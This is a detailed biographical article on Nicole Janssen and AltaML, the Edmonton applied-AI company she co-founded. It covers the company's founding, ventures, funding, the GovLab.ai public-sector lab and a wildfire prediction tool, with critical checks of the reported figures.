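# Nicole Janssen: co-founder and co-CEO of AltaML

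## Education, earlier businesses and the founding of AltaML

Nicole Janssen is an Edmonton entrepreneur who founded AltaML with Cory Janssen in 2018. The company builds artificial intelligence systems for businesses and governments, and they led it as co-CEOs. She is known mostly for AltaML, and also for her seat on the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which has advised Canada's federal government since 2019. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that Ottawa added executives from AltaML and several other firms when it gave the council a stronger industry focus. It is unclear whether she is still co-CEO. In mid-2026, the *Member biographies* published by the federal innovation department (ISED) still listed her in that role, while AltaML's website listed Cory alone as chief executive.

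Machine learning, the "ML" in the company's name, means making software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A program that predicts when a robot will break down, for example, can learn the warning signs from records of past breakdowns. Applied AI uses existing research to build such systems for an organisation's own problems. Places like the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton do new research. Amii is one of Canada's three national AI institutes, along with Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

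### Junior Achievement and university

Janssen traces her start in business to her mother's company and to a high school programme. Her mother worked for a government-funded body, and when the funding ended, one of its main clients asked her to set up on her own. Janssen told this story on a podcast that AltaML wrote up, and called her mother an entrepreneur "by accident". She said in Women of Influence's *Meet Nicole Janssen, Co-Founder & Co-CEO of AltaML* (2021) that her first job was as bookkeeper for her mother's company.

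Junior Achievement, an organisation that encourages students to start companies, ran the high school programme. In its Company Program a group of students spends several months building a business together, and Janssen's group made wooden piggy banks in the shape of a bear. She won a national Achiever of the Year award, according to Transforming Edmonton's *Innovation and excellence in Edmonton*, a City of Edmonton interview from about December 2021. At the ceremony she spoke after Gerald Ford, the former US president, who had contrasted the students in the room with students from broken homes. She contradicted him, saying that her mother had been a single parent for a time and that she felt lucky to have had her. The anecdote rests on her memory of an evening some two decades earlier, and the interview gives no year for the award. She told Women of Influence that without the programme she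 might have taken a different path. She later chaired Junior Achievement's board for northern Alberta and the Northwest Territories.

*Nicole Janssen ('02 BCom)*, an alumni profile from the University of Alberta's business school (Adams, 2020), lists her degree as a Bachelor of Commerce from 2002. The profile is good evidence because the school taught her. Women in AI, which gave her an award in 2023, describes the degree as one in International Business, a detail missing from the alumni profile.

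Janssen told Adams that what she enjoyed most at university was a student group in the business faculty, which she belonged to throughout her degree. It gave her practice in running meetings and conferences, reading financial statements and calling on companies, but she doesn't mention any computing. She met some of her most valued business colleagues there.

### Real estate and online media

Before AltaML, Janssen worked as a real estate broker. She told Transforming Edmonton that this work had nothing to do with AI, but she did not give dates or name a brokerage. She also co-founded Stratus Holdings, a private real estate investment firm, and Janalta Interactive, an online media company.

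Taproot Edmonton's *AltaML's Nicole Janssen honoured as a top female entrepreneur* (2021), a Vector Institute speaker biography and the Women of Influence profile all use almost the same words to describe the two firms. They probably drew on one biography from AltaML, so they are better counted as a single source. None gives a founding year for either firm. The only information on Stratus is the one-line description, which doesn't name any partners or properties or indicate whether the firm still operates.

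Janalta is better documented, and its history begins with Cory Janssen, who was Nicole's husband when AltaML was founded. He started in business as a student at the University of Alberta and co-founded the financial education website Investopedia in 1999. He and his partners sold it to Forbes Media in 2007, according to the dates in the University of Alberta's short biography, *Cory Janssen*.

According to a 2019 Edmonton Journal profile of Cory, which AltaML reposted as *Edmonton Biz Whiz Sets Out to Make Big Bucks in Artificial Intelligence*, he and his friend Cory Wagner had wanted to build a large, comprehensive investment site but lacked the resources. For Investopedia, they instead wrote a dictionary of investment terms, reasoning that definitions stay useful and might draw readers for years. Nicole told Adams that Janalta applied that model to other subjects "many times over". An internship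 listing from Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that funds research internships with companies, describes Janalta as making websites and products for niche industries and working with advertisers who wanted to reach those readers. It had a small office staff because writers, editors and contractors around the world produced the content. Nicole put the audience at 4 million users a month in September 2020.

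The sources disagree about whose business Janalta was. Adams called Nicole its co-founder and CEO, but the Edmonton Journal credited Cory alone with starting Techopedia, Safeopedia and Corrosionpedia after the Investopedia sale. Those appear to be Janalta sites, although the newspaper did not name the company.

It is also unclear what became of Janalta. In 2020 Nicole described it as one of two active businesses, and in the 2021 interview she said that she and Cory "have" a digital media business. A later republication, City of Edmonton's *Nicole Janssen*, changes the verb to "had". They may have sold or closed the company, but the changed verb is weak evidence of either.

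### How AltaML began

A company that depends on publishing articles every day has good reason to watch for machines that can write them. Janssen's fullest account of what happened next is in *Using AI to create solutions for businesses and government*, her interview with Robins for the Canadian publication Research Money. The interview must date from 2025 or later, because its introduction mentions a medal she received in February 2025.

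She and Cory had read that software might soon generate text, and they expected it to disrupt digital media. They also thought an algorithm that produced articles ready to rank well in search engines would transform Janalta's business. In 2016 they took the idea to Amii and began a research project on whether it could be done. She said the project eventually found that it could. But Janalta still had no program that could write an article, and the couple needed staff to build one.

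The Janssens set out to hire one data scientist. The University of Alberta said in December 2018 that its computing science department consistently ranked among the top three in the world for AI and machine learning. The Janssens had lived nearby without noticing the department's reputation, which Nicole admitted was embarrassing for a local. The graduates impressed them so much that they hired four people.

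Janssen told Transforming Edmonton that she and Cory put the whole team of four on the problem and asked to hear back when it was solved. "That doesn't actually work," she said, but they did not know that yet. She told Robins that they had been "hundreds of billions of dollars short" of what the problem required. She gave no cost estimate to support the figure, which sounds like exaggeration for effect, but a small publisher could not have paid for a general writing machine.

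After the failure, Janssen saw a different business opportunity. She reasoned that if a quick-moving technology company found this so hard, large organisations with a great deal of data would struggle too, and they had more to gain. Meanwhile, other entrepreneurs were telling the Janssens that they needed to get into machine learning, but none of them knew where to start. The Janssens asked what they would pay for help. The first clients were a couple of companies whose owners the Janssens knew. AltaML started in February 2018 with four employees, presumably the same four, and incorporated that year.

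The founders first planned to learn from one customer, collect ideas and turn them into their own software products. They had not thought of working in partnership with other organisations, which later became central to the company. AltaML now says it chose applied AI because most AI projects fail between a working model and a working solution. This claim is promotional, but it describes what had happened at Janalta fairly well.

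### Where the accounts agree and differ

Other evidence supports the outline of this story. The university's announcement shows that AltaML was in business by December 2018. The 2019 Edmonton Journal profile reports that it grew from zero to 40 people in 14 months, which fits a start in February 2018. The worry about automated writing also seems genuine. In 2019 Cory described the attempt to automate Janalta's articles, and in 2020 and 2021 Nicole spoke of the threat to digital media, all before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Without those statements, her comment to Robins that the technology they had read about "eventually became ChatGPT" could be taken for hindsight.

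The 2016 project is less well documented. Only the Research Money interview gives the year and Amii's role. In the City of Edmonton interview, Janssen began the story with the hiring. Cory told the newspaper that he had gone to the university's machine learning researchers for help getting computers to write rough drafts. This is probably the same episode, but the profile doesn't date it.

The two founders' accounts of how that attempt turned out seem to conflict. Nicole said it could be done. Cory said they had no success whatsoever, partly because they had chosen an extremely complex problem. Both accounts can be true if she was describing what the research found to be possible and he was describing what they managed to build, and her remark about the missing billions comes close to conceding his point. Cory's account deserves more weight on whether the project produced anything usable,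 because he gave it within about three years of the project's start and it flatters him less. Nicole was recalling the project roughly nine years afterwards.

They also remember the customers differently. In Nicole's account, people were already asking for machine learning. Cory said that the companies he approached were often sceptical and misinformed, and expected "robots doing backflips and Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. They may have been talking about different customers, since her first clients were acquaintances, whereas by 2019 Cory was interested in large Alberta businesses with data to mine. If so, the easy start is weak evidence of demand outside the couple's own circle.

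The accounts differ most in how they credit the two founders. The newspaper mentions "his wife Nicole" once, as a partner in starting the company. After that, "Janssen" means Cory, the only person it quotes. It credits him with the attempt at automated writing and the discovery of the university's talent, and calls AltaML "Janssen's new company". The university's 2018 announcement is a little more even. It names both Janssens as co-founders and alumni, then quotes Cory as "AltaML's CEO". Nicole nearly always says "we" and does not separate her share of the work from his. The accounts do not conflict on the basic course of events, but they do not establish which founder did what.

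The profile includes details that Nicole's interviews leave out, though the interviews cover the mistakes better. AltaML is short for Alberta Machine Learning, and the plan in 2019 was to bring the university's research to health care, oil and gas, and construction. Cory called himself a capitalist who wanted to make a lot of money, and he also hoped to keep foreign scientists who had trained in Edmonton from leaving.

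### A founder without technical training

Janssen told Transforming Edmonton that she does not know how to make a machine learning model "to save my life" and that she can do high school maths. By her account, she contributes confidence as a founder, or at least the appearance of it, by telling people she can do something and then finding out how. She also says she gathers capable people who can do what she cannot.

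She credits some of this to Richard Branson, the founder of the Virgin Group, with whom she once spent a week on Necker Island. His advice was to say yes to an interesting opportunity and work out how to do it afterwards. This did not come naturally to Janssen, who told Adams that she makes lists and is uneasy until she has explored every risk. Her compromise is to say yes and then start planning at once.

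Some of the work in an AI company requires no mathematics. Janssen told Robins that AltaML required more teaching than her earlier businesses because clients understood neither the opportunities nor the risks, and that much of the work of putting a system into use was getting people to accept it. She also tries to keep clients from becoming attached to the newest method before they understand their own problem, and sometimes the best tool is not AI.

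Promising first and learning later has an obvious drawback when the founders cannot judge how hard a technical problem is, and Janalta's experience with its four data scientists is a fair example. Her advice to other entrepreneurs is more cautious than Branson's. She told Adams that they should make a small bet and wait to build the whole business until there is evidence that other people think the idea is good. AltaML began more or less that way, with a few companies owned by people she and Cory already knew.

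## The co-CEO role and AltaML's growth

Nicole and Cory Janssen shared the title of chief executive for several years, but there is little public evidence of how they divided the work. Women of Influence, in a March 2023 profile, and the Vector Institute both mention only one duty for Nicole, which was overseeing the growth of AltaML's business across agriculture, financial services, energy and health. The two texts are so alike that they probably come from the company, and the duty is so broad that it could include almost anything a chief executive does.

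Nicole seems to have stayed closer to AltaML's clients, and Cory to the new companies AltaML was helping to create. When AltaML hired Duncan Mundell to run "Invent", the client side of its business, Nicole welcomed him in the company's announcement. Cory did the same for Craig Haney, who was hired as Head of Ventures to look after the new companies. Cory was also managing director of the fund meant to invest in those companies, according to the CVCA, Canada's venture capital association. But a quotation in a press release only shows who spoke for the company that day, and the two may well have often worked on both sides of the business.

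The Janssens may not have shared the CEO title from the founding. AIMCo (2019), an investment manager owned by the Alberta government, quoted Cory as "AltaML CEO" when it announced a joint venture with the company that June. The University of Alberta had done the same six months earlier. By June 2021, AltaML was calling him co-CEO. Either the Janssens began sharing the title in between, or AltaML's partners had got his title wrong.

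Both Janssens sat on AltaML's board, along with Darren Rawson, the chair, Mary Cameron and Terry Freeman. In an undated announcement, AltaML named two more directors, Debora Bielecki and Niki Panich. Bielecki was a former Hewlett-Packard executive who also served on the board of the Bank of Canada, and Panich was a Calgary family physician who had worked as a health technology consultant. With seven directors, the co-CEOs could not win a board vote on their own. Their ownership share would matter more, but the announcement doesn't include it.

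Janssen told Transforming Edmonton in late 2021 that a chief executive's job is "very, very different" at 120 people from what it is at ten. In AltaML's *Nicole Janssen Named a 2021 RBC Canadian Women Entrepreneur Award Finalist*, from that September, she said growth had required her to "progressively let go of things" she was used to leading. AltaML's hiring of executives to run each side of the business fits that description. Keeping employees also became a problem as the company grew. Remote work had made it possible to earn a Silicon Valley salary while living in Edmonton, and AltaML was losing people.

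She also had to find a leadership style that suited her. She told Robins that at the start she looked up the traits of successful technology CEOs, found that they all came from men, and tried to copy some anyway, which she called "a complete disaster". She did better when she relied on her own strengths and admitted her doubts. She now thinks those doubts make her a better leader because they keep her asking what she could improve.

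### Custom systems and a venture studio

Part of AltaML's business is building custom AI systems for large organisations. On a podcast that AltaML wrote up, Janssen said the company works with businesses and public bodies from the first idea through to software that fits into their existing operations. Each system uses the client's data to address one of the client's problems. Clients have included the oil company Suncor, the Alberta bank ATB Financial and the provincial government.

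The other side is a venture studio, a business that helps create new companies. Janssen told Robins that AltaML acts as their technical co-founder, so it supplies the people who can build the software. According to the CVCA profile, ideas come from work with clients, from outside founders and from AltaML's own product team. After the studio builds a company, a separate fund, AltaML Fund I, can provide early investment. AltaML was still closing the fund when the profile appeared.

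The client work is supposed to give the studio ideas for new ventures. A team that builds a system for one energy company learns how the industry works and what data it has, and may notice that other energy companies have the same problem. A new venture can then sell a product to all of them. This is financially attractive because a company can sell the same software many times, while custom work needs more staff for every new client.

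Janssen told Robins that this model "hasn't really changed" since the founding, which is only loosely true. AltaML still hopes to use paid client work to find something it can sell more widely, but its approach has changed. The founders first planned to sell their own software products without partners, and in 2021 Janssen told Transforming Edmonton that the route to their goal had changed several times. The CVCA profile describes the studio as a recent addition, set up after AltaML had launched five ventures.

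### From idea to daily use

AltaML's *We build AI that works in the real world* sets out six phases for every client project: ideate, assess feasibility, experiment, pilot, deploy, and monitor and evolve. The example below is a tool for answering questions about safety codes, which AltaML built for the Alberta government through the GovLab.ai programme. Janssen described the original problem and the finished tool to Robins but not the steps between, so the account of those steps illustrates how the phases could apply rather than what happened.

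In the first phase, AltaML and the client look for the specific tasks where AI would be most valuable. For the government, one such task was answering the detailed questions that companies emailed about the codes. Companies often could not go on with a building project until they had an answer, and a reply took several weeks. Highly trained government engineers wrote the replies. The work was expensive, and it was essentially looking things up in long documents.

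Next, AltaML checks whether the idea is technically possible and likely to repay its cost. For this tool, that would mean asking whether software could read the codes reliably and how much engineering time it would save. In the experiment phase, AltaML builds a rough working version and tests it on real data, for example by giving the model questions that engineers have already answered and comparing the answers. In a pilot, the client's staff try the system and AltaML revises it as they find faults.

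In the deployment phase, the safety-code tool finds the relevant material and drafts a reply, which a person reviews before sending. Janssen said the response time fell to two minutes and would be instant without the review. She gave no figure for how often reviewers correct a draft, which would be useful to know because someone who approves complex answers in two minutes could miss a mistake. In the last phase, AltaML maintains and improves the system. Any tool of this kind needs that work because changes to the codes can make a correct answer wrong.

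Many AI projects stop before deployment. Janssen told Robins that this often happens to good systems because staff are afraid of AI or nobody has managed the change in how they work, so she does not count a working model as a success. AltaML says its mission is to "elevate human potential", and she argued that it cannot claim to do so unless people use what it builds. The company was starting to measure its projects by their actual effects on people, prosperity and the planet rather than their potential ones.

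The standard is sensible, and demanding for a company that sells AI projects. AltaML's best-known statistic does not meet it. The list of accomplishments Robins published with the interview refers to "tackling" more than 450 use cases, and by August 2026 AltaML was describing the same number as "delivered". Readers can't tell from either word how many systems are still running. GovLab.ai is more open about this. At the time of the interview, it had six projects in daily use and more than 20 others at various stages.

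### AlphaLayer, BlueMarvel AI and Jurisage

AltaML's best-documented ventures each began with a partner that knew an industry well. The first was AlphaLayer, which AIMCo and AltaML announced on 10 June 2019. They planned to build machine learning tools for investment managers, with AIMCo contributing its knowledge of investing and AltaML its technology and data scientists. AIMCo's chief executive hoped for better returns, risk management or productivity, and Cory said the partners had already found many use cases. The announcement didn't include ownership shares or any financial targets for judging AlphaLayer's results.

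In September 2021 AltaML and Spartan Controls, an industrial automation company, started BlueMarvel AI in Calgary to develop AI for industrial operations. *News*, AltaML's list of its announcements and press coverage, gives the date but has no later entry on how BlueMarvel AI fared.

Jurisage has the clearest outcome. AltaML and Compass Law launched it in February 2022 to apply machine learning to legal research and case law. In September 2023, Jurisage agreed to merge with CiteRight, another Canadian legal technology company, and the two became Jurisage Group. On 10 June 2026, Clio (2026), a Canadian company that sells software to law firms, announced that it had bought Jurisage.

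Clio bought Jurisage mainly for its data. BetaKit's *Clio acquires fellow Canadian legaltech firm Jurisage* explains that Clio was moving into AI for legal research and drafting and needed good legal material. Jurisage had a dataset of more than 470,000 Canadian cases, prepared for use by AI systems. The acquisition fits AltaML's earlier argument to the CVCA that successful AI products combine a close understanding of people's work with better data than competitors have. AltaML had also warned that a thin layer of software on top of someone else's language model gives no lasting advantage.

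The sale is good evidence that AltaML helped create something an outside company wanted. It is weaker evidence of how much AltaML earned, because the company's news entry on the acquisition doesn't include the price or the share AltaML still held after the merger with CiteRight. Janssen's own part in the venture is also unclear.

The list that Robins published shows seven "graduated" ventures by 2025 or later, up from an earlier count of five. The list doesn't define "graduated", which might mean that a venture had raised its own money or only that it had left the studio.

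### Staff and revenue

AltaML had four employees in February 2018 and about 120 in late 2021. Janssen's figures for the years between are a little high. In a video for PrairiesCan, the federal agency for economic development on the Prairies, she said that AltaML finished its first year with 50 people and had doubled every year since. The Edmonton Journal's 2019 profile of Cory put the number at 40 after 14 months. Doubling twice from 50 would have brought AltaML to 200 people, well above the 120 or so reported on the same federal page. She may have been thinking of revenue.

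Even so, AltaML grew fast, and PrairiesCan called it the largest AI employer in Alberta at the time. Its staff numbers seem to have stopped rising after 2021. In August 2026 AltaML gave its size as "more than 100 AI and industry experts", in offices in Edmonton, Calgary, Toronto and Waterloo. That figure is a minimum and may leave out administrative staff, so it does not prove that the company has shrunk, but it does not indicate growth either.

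AltaML reports in its publicity that its revenue grew 2,309% between 2018 and 2021. The company ranked 18th of 430 on the Globe and Mail's 2022 list of Canada's top growing companies, 71st on Deloitte's Technology Fast 500 and 13th on Deloitte's Canadian Fast 50. All three rankings use the same growth figure, so they are not separate evidence of growth.

Growth of 100% means that revenue has doubled, because the company has added an amount equal to what it started with. Growth of 2,309% adds 23.09 times the starting amount, so revenue in 2021 was

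1 + 23.09 = 24.09

times revenue in 2018, or about 24 times as large. On average it nearly tripled each year.

AltaML gives only the percentage growth in its revenue, which can't be judged without the first year's figure. The same growth rate would mean revenue of about $2.4 million in 2021 if the company took in $100,000 in 2018, or about $24 million if it took in $1 million. The starting year was also unusually easy to improve on, because AltaML only began work that February.

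The rankings show that AltaML found many more paying customers in its first years, but not whether it made a profit. They stop at 2021, and the company's list of news contains no comparable revenue figure for any later year.

### Federal support and the VerticalScope investment

In June 2021 Western Economic Diversification Canada, the federal agency that preceded PrairiesCan, agreed to lend AltaML up to $1 million, interest-free, over three years. AltaML was to use the money to hire people to develop its own AI products. It would begin repayment a year after the project ended, when it expected those products to be earning money. Cory said in the PrairiesCan video that the support had helped the company keep its team and continue hiring through the pandemic.

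AltaML had also raised private capital by then. Janssen mentioned this to Transforming Edmonton, without saying how much or from whom, as an example of a "flashy" success that mattered less to her than what the company had learned.

A larger sum followed on 9 July 2026, when VerticalScope, a Toronto company that runs more than 1,200 online communities for enthusiasts, announced a US$6.1 million investment. Most of the deal is a loan. Osler's *AltaML in its US$6.1-million strategic investment from VerticalScope* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised AltaML, describes an 18-month secured promissory note that bears interest. Because the note is secured, VerticalScope can claim assets AltaML has pledged if AltaML fails to repay. VerticalScope also received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy preferred shares in AltaML within five years.

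Osler gives neither the interest rate nor the share price, so the deal does not publicly establish AltaML's value. If the 18 months began with the announcement, the loan is due around January 2028. AltaML plans to spend the money on day-to-day operations, sales and AltaForge, its platform for building and managing AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. A platform that AltaML can reuse across clients is closer than custom work to the software business the Janssens first had in mind.

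VerticalScope was already a client. In its first-quarter 2026 results, it announced a partnership with AltaML to speed up its use of AI agents and lower its costs relative to its revenue (VerticalScope, 2026). Cory Janssen is also a director of VerticalScope. Shareholders re-elected him on 3 June with 94% of the vote, five weeks before VerticalScope announced the investment (VerticalScope, 2026).

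VerticalScope disclosed the conflict of interest in its second-quarter report, *Posts year-over-year MAU and Adjusted EBITDA growth* (2026). The company classed both the client work and the investment as related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and someone with influence over it. It said Cory took no part in the board's approval of either, and that the two sides negotiated at arm's length on reasonable commercial terms. Those are the proper steps, but the assurance that they were followed comes from one of the parties to the deals.

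The investment was also a big commitment for the lender, VerticalScope, which borrowed US$6 million to make it, equal to more than 40% of its revenue for the quarter. That might show confidence in AltaML's work, which VerticalScope knew as a customer. But it is weaker evidence of AltaML's standing with investors than the same amount from a lender with no connection to AltaML's chief executive.

### Who is chief executive now

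VerticalScope's report describes Cory as "the Chief Executive Officer of AltaML" and doesn't mention a co-CEO. AltaML also called him CEO in January 2026, when he won an award from the Edmonton Chamber of Commerce, and again that August. Mitacs gave him the same title in an undated announcement of a new internship agreement.

This evidence isn't conclusive on its own, because people were calling Cory the CEO as early as 2018. AltaML's own leadership page is stronger evidence. In August 2026 it listed four executives: Cory as chief executive, and the heads of operations, finance and technology. Nicole's name appeared only in the company's history, as a co-founder.

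That same month, ISED still listed her as co-CEO in its biographies of the federal AI council's members, but the title was probably out of date. AltaML's own website also still carried an old title in August 2026, when its profile of Cory had "Co-CEO" in the heading and "CEO" in the text.

AltaML's news list, which runs from late 2020 to August 2026, has no announcement of a change, so the date has to be inferred from the titles used for her. The last dated entry that calls Nicole co-CEO is from 25 September 2024. She probably kept the title for at least a few more months, because Robins and ISED both used it in biographies that mention the medal she received in February 2025. But those biographies share some wording, and whoever added the medal may have left an old title in place.

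In September 2025, the notes to Hub Podcasts' *How Alberta could lead the AI revolution* (2025) introduced her as "co-founder of AltaML" but gave the other two guests' current job titles. This seems to be a small sign that her role had changed, since AltaML had sometimes called her just "co-founder" when she was certainly co-CEO. She most likely gave up the co-CEO title between February 2025 and January 2026, though it could have been as early as autumn 2024 if the biographies were already out of date. AltaML gives no reason in its news list, and its announcement about the board is undated, so it doesn't show whether she is still a director.

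## Work with the University of Alberta, Amii and the Alberta government

Janssen doubts that she and Cory would have started AltaML without Edmonton's AI graduates, whom she described to Transforming Edmonton as "a huge advantage". In a 2025 interview, The 311 Podcast's *From AI Venture Studio to GovLab with Nicole Janssen*, she said that professors who trust AltaML send it their best students as interns, that the interns work on client projects, and that clients often hire them.

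### The university gift and the Attabotics project

In December 2018, ten months after it started work, AltaML pledged $1.35 million to the University of Alberta's Faculty of Science. The largest commitment was a five-year professorship in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Janalta had faced a problem of this kind when it tried and failed to automate its articles. The pledge also covered research and teaching in the field and a programme at the faculty's new Student Innovation Centre.

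AltaML expected some benefit in return. Cory told the University of Alberta that the agreement should lead to joint research and to new companies that would keep graduates in the province. Mario Nascimento, who chaired the computing science department, was to join AltaML's board. His seat would give a young company advice from someone who knew its main source of staff, but would also tie the head of a public department to a company that hired his students. He was not among the seven directors in AltaML's later board announcement, so he had either left by then or never joined.

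AltaML worked with Amii again in 2021, five years after the Janssens' first research project there. They partnered with Attabotics, a Calgary company whose robots fetched goods from a dense three-dimensional storage grid. In Amii's announcement (2021), Janssen said the partners were "already seeing promising results". She told Transforming Edmonton that Attabotics wanted to predict when its robots would need maintenance, and that AltaML hoped to apply the lessons elsewhere.

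The best-documented result concerns a different problem. Amii later described research on choosing which bin a robot should fetch when several bins hold the same product and other robots keep moving them. Its scientists trained a model in simulation, where they could run thousands of trips in the 45 seconds a real robot might need for one. Attabotics had hoped to get 25% more packages out of a warehouse in a given time, and Amii reported a much larger gain but didn't give the figure. Everyone who wrote the paper came from Amii or Attabotics, so it is not evidence of anything AltaML built. Attabotics closed in mid-2025 after losing nearly $50 million the year before, according to BetaKit's *Robotics startup Attabotics closes down and terminates employees*.

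### The Applied AI Lab in Calgary

Calgary had fewer data scientists than Edmonton, and AltaML expected to compete for them with large companies and startups. Competing for them could "burn bridges", according to *Building Calgary's applied AI talent pool*, published by The A100, a technology group to which Cory belongs. AltaML responded by training more people.

The Applied AI Lab opened in October 2020 with four partners: Suncor, ATB Financial, Spartan Controls and the electricity company TransAlta. The partners supplied real problems and gave controlled access to their data, and AltaML supervised paid interns who worked on the problems for three months. The Opportunity Calgary Investment Fund, set up by the City of Calgary, agreed to provide up to $3.25 million over three years. AltaML (2020) planned for about 240 interns, or up to roughly $13,500 of public money per intern.

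All eight interns in the first group found jobs with Calgary companies, seven of them within 60 days. But AltaML had chosen them from more than 500 applicants, so they might have found work without the internship.

### How GovLab.ai works

GovLab.ai (GovLab) applies the Calgary model to government. Celia Wanderley, then AltaML's chief customer officer, said in University Affairs' *New AI lab in Alberta will help train students for a digital economy* that demand for the Calgary lab had outgrown its capacity, so AltaML proposed a public version to the province. Janssen told Robins that during an earlier project for the Alberta government, she was impressed by the problems AI could solve there.

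The province announced the lab on 3 May 2022 with funding of $3.4 million a year, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Province creates public sector AI lab with AltaML* (2022). The Government of Alberta has since put its investment at $21.6 million over five years ending in 2027. That is more than the $17 million that five years at the original rate would cost, so it either raised the budget or included other costs. AltaML and Mitacs each committed $1 million to the first year. Janssen has also served as a director of Mitacs, according to Women of Influence, so she has held roles at two of the three partners.

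Her main argument for the lab is about procurement. A government usually decides what it wants, publishes a request for proposals and holds the winning company to the specification. Janssen told Robins that this works badly for AI because nobody knows what the data can support until work begins. For example, a province might order software to predict the year each bridge will need repair, but the developers might find that the inspection records are too patchy for that and only good enough to show which bridges to inspect first. Under a fixed contract, they would have to pursue the original target or renegotiate.

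GovLab funds work in short stages. AltaML helps departments find possible uses and check the data and likely return. The departments then pitch their ideas to a governance group, which decides what to fund for the next quarter. This lets the group drop weak projects early. By the time of GovLab's *2023–2024 Impact Report*, the lab had collected 387 ideas, completed 17 projects and put three products into use.

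The province owns what the lab builds and lets other public bodies use it. Calgary, Edmonton and Cancer Care Alberta have joined as "tenants". Janssen asked Robins why Edmonton should pay to build something that Calgary already had. Her example was hypothetical, and the clearest cases of reuse are inside the provincial government. GovLab's *2025–2026 Impact Report* describes a research tool used in five provincial units and a school planning model that grew from two communities to 17.

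Students and recent graduates, called associates, do much of the work alongside AltaML's staff and public servants, who join as residents. New groups start every four months. Some associates write software, while others work out what a department needs and explain it to the developers. Janssen said on The 311 Podcast that new AI graduates rarely think of government first but will apply to a startup, then discover that public problems interest them. She added that everyone the Alberta government had hired in this area had been a GovLab intern.

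She also told Robins that thousands of people apply for "only a hundred spots every year". The lab has received more than 8,000 applications, but the total number of interns it had hired rose from 81 to 112 between its last two annual reports, which suggests about 30 places a year. She may have been including AltaML's other internships.

AltaML can license the lab's work from the province for a limited time, then build and sell products based on it, partly through its venture studio. Janssen told Robins that the province then receives a share of the revenue, but said on the podcast that it receives a share of the profit. The difference matters because a product can sell well for years without making a profit. She hopes the payments will eventually cover the cost of the lab, which is $21.6 million over five years, or about $4.3 million a year. If the province received 10% of revenue, a rate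 chosen only for illustration, AltaML would need annual sales of $43 million from these products to cover that cost. In 2025 Janssen said that none of them was fully on the market yet.

### The case for GovLab and the criticism

GovLab's design suits uncertain projects. The province risks a few months of work at a time, keeps ownership of the results and gets to know possible employees. The design could also save other public bodies from paying for the same software again.

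Eleni Stroulia, a computing scientist who was acting vice-dean of science at the University of Alberta, made the main published criticism when the lab opened. She welcomed the project and the experience it would give students, but told University Affairs that she wanted "a more specific role for university researchers". She argued that universities have broader and deeper expertise than a single company or government. Wanderley replied that universities were partners because they supplied the talent, which doesn't quite address her request that researchers help shape the work. The university has since joined as a client, with a tool for screening admissions documents, but not in the research role she described.

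The lab's flexibility also makes it less accountable. Paul Bellows, who hosts The 311 Podcast, praised it for letting bad ideas fail quickly and "without public visibility". This helps officials admit mistakes, but it also makes it harder for taxpayers to learn what the failures cost. AltaML proposed the lab, helps departments choose ideas, builds the systems and may sell products based on them. It therefore has a reason to prefer problems with a commercial market, and the governance group needs to be independent enough to resist that.

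### Checking the reported results

The accomplishments published with Robins's interview include a "$32.5 million annual potential return on investment" from GovLab's solutions. This is an estimate of what the systems could be worth, not money the province has saved. The lab's 2023–2024 report had a similar figure, $32.3 million, but called it "potential value identified" and did not describe it as annual. On its sales page, *GovLab*, AltaML reports $32.2 million in potential value and claims this "proves the tangible ROI", which an estimate can't do. In its 2025–2026 report, GovLab claimed "hundreds of millions" in potential value.

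The school planning model shows how far potential and measured benefits can differ. GovLab reports that it cut the time needed to analyse a proposal from 40 minutes to 7.5. With about 440 proposals a year, the saving is

440 × 32.5 minutes ≈ 238 hours,

or several weeks of one analyst's time. The lab also notes that a school for 900 students can cost up to $16 million more than one for 600. A single decision to build the smaller school would add half as much potential value as the whole $32.5 million, but only if the province would otherwise have built the larger one.

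The employment figures don't add up. Robins's list has 67 associates, with 63 employed or back in school, seven in their first term and three looking for work. Those groups total 73, so they must overlap or include people outside the 67. The list gives 95% for the 63 and 54.5% for the 36 who had found jobs or further internships. Both percentages fit a total of 66, the 63 plus the three looking for work, whereas a total of 67 would give 94% and 53.7%. AltaML probably based the percentages on people who had left the lab and counted at least some current interns separately.

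The 95% is also less impressive than it sounds. If the 36 are part of the 63, the other 27 had gone back to school, as students normally do after an internship.

### Wildfire prediction

Alberta's wildfire duty officers decide each day where to place crews, helicopters and equipment for the next day. They already had a rating of how severe a fire could become, but not of how likely one was to start. AltaML took three months to build a tool that estimates this likelihood, and piloted it in 2022. The tool is trained on data about past fires, weather and forest conditions, and accounts for long weekends, when more people are outdoors. Officers see a map of the province's ten forest regions, coloured by the chance of a new fire the next day.

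Janssen told Robins that the officers can now "predict a wildfire with 80 percent accuracy 24 hours in advance". Graham Erickson, a machine learning developer at AltaML, was more specific in CTV News Edmonton's *How Alberta uses artificial intelligence for wildland firefighting*. When the tool predicts a fire, it is right 80% of the time (its precision), but it predicts only about half of the fires that happen (its recall). Accuracy normally means the share of all forecasts that are right, including forecasts of no fire.

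Accuracy alone would reveal little about how useful the tool is. Suppose it makes one forecast a day for each of ten regions over 200 days, or 2,000 forecasts in a season, and new fires start in 80 of those cases. The table compares a useless tool that never predicts a fire with one that matches Erickson's two percentages.

| | Never predicts a fire | 80% precision, 50% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fires predicted | 0 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
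| False alarms | 0 | 10 |
| Correct forecasts | 1,920 of 2,000 (96%) | 1,950 of 2,000 (97.5%) |

The useless tool is 96% accurate because most days have no fire. The other tool is only slightly more accurate, although it warns of 40 fires. If "80% accuracy" had its usual meaning here, the tool would do worse than a rule that always predicted no fire. Erickson's figures describe a much more useful tool, as long as officers remember that half the fires come without a warning.

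The forecasts are also less precise about location than Janssen implied on the podcast, where she said the tool could predict where a wildfire will be. The ten regions cover 39 million hectares, so the average region is nearly as large as Switzerland. Ed Trenchard, a provincial wildfire specialist, acknowledged weaknesses in the tool's location accuracy in *Alberta partnering with AI company to try to predict wildfires*, a 2023 Canadian Press story published by CTV News Edmonton. He hoped the tool would one day pinpoint the next fire on a map.

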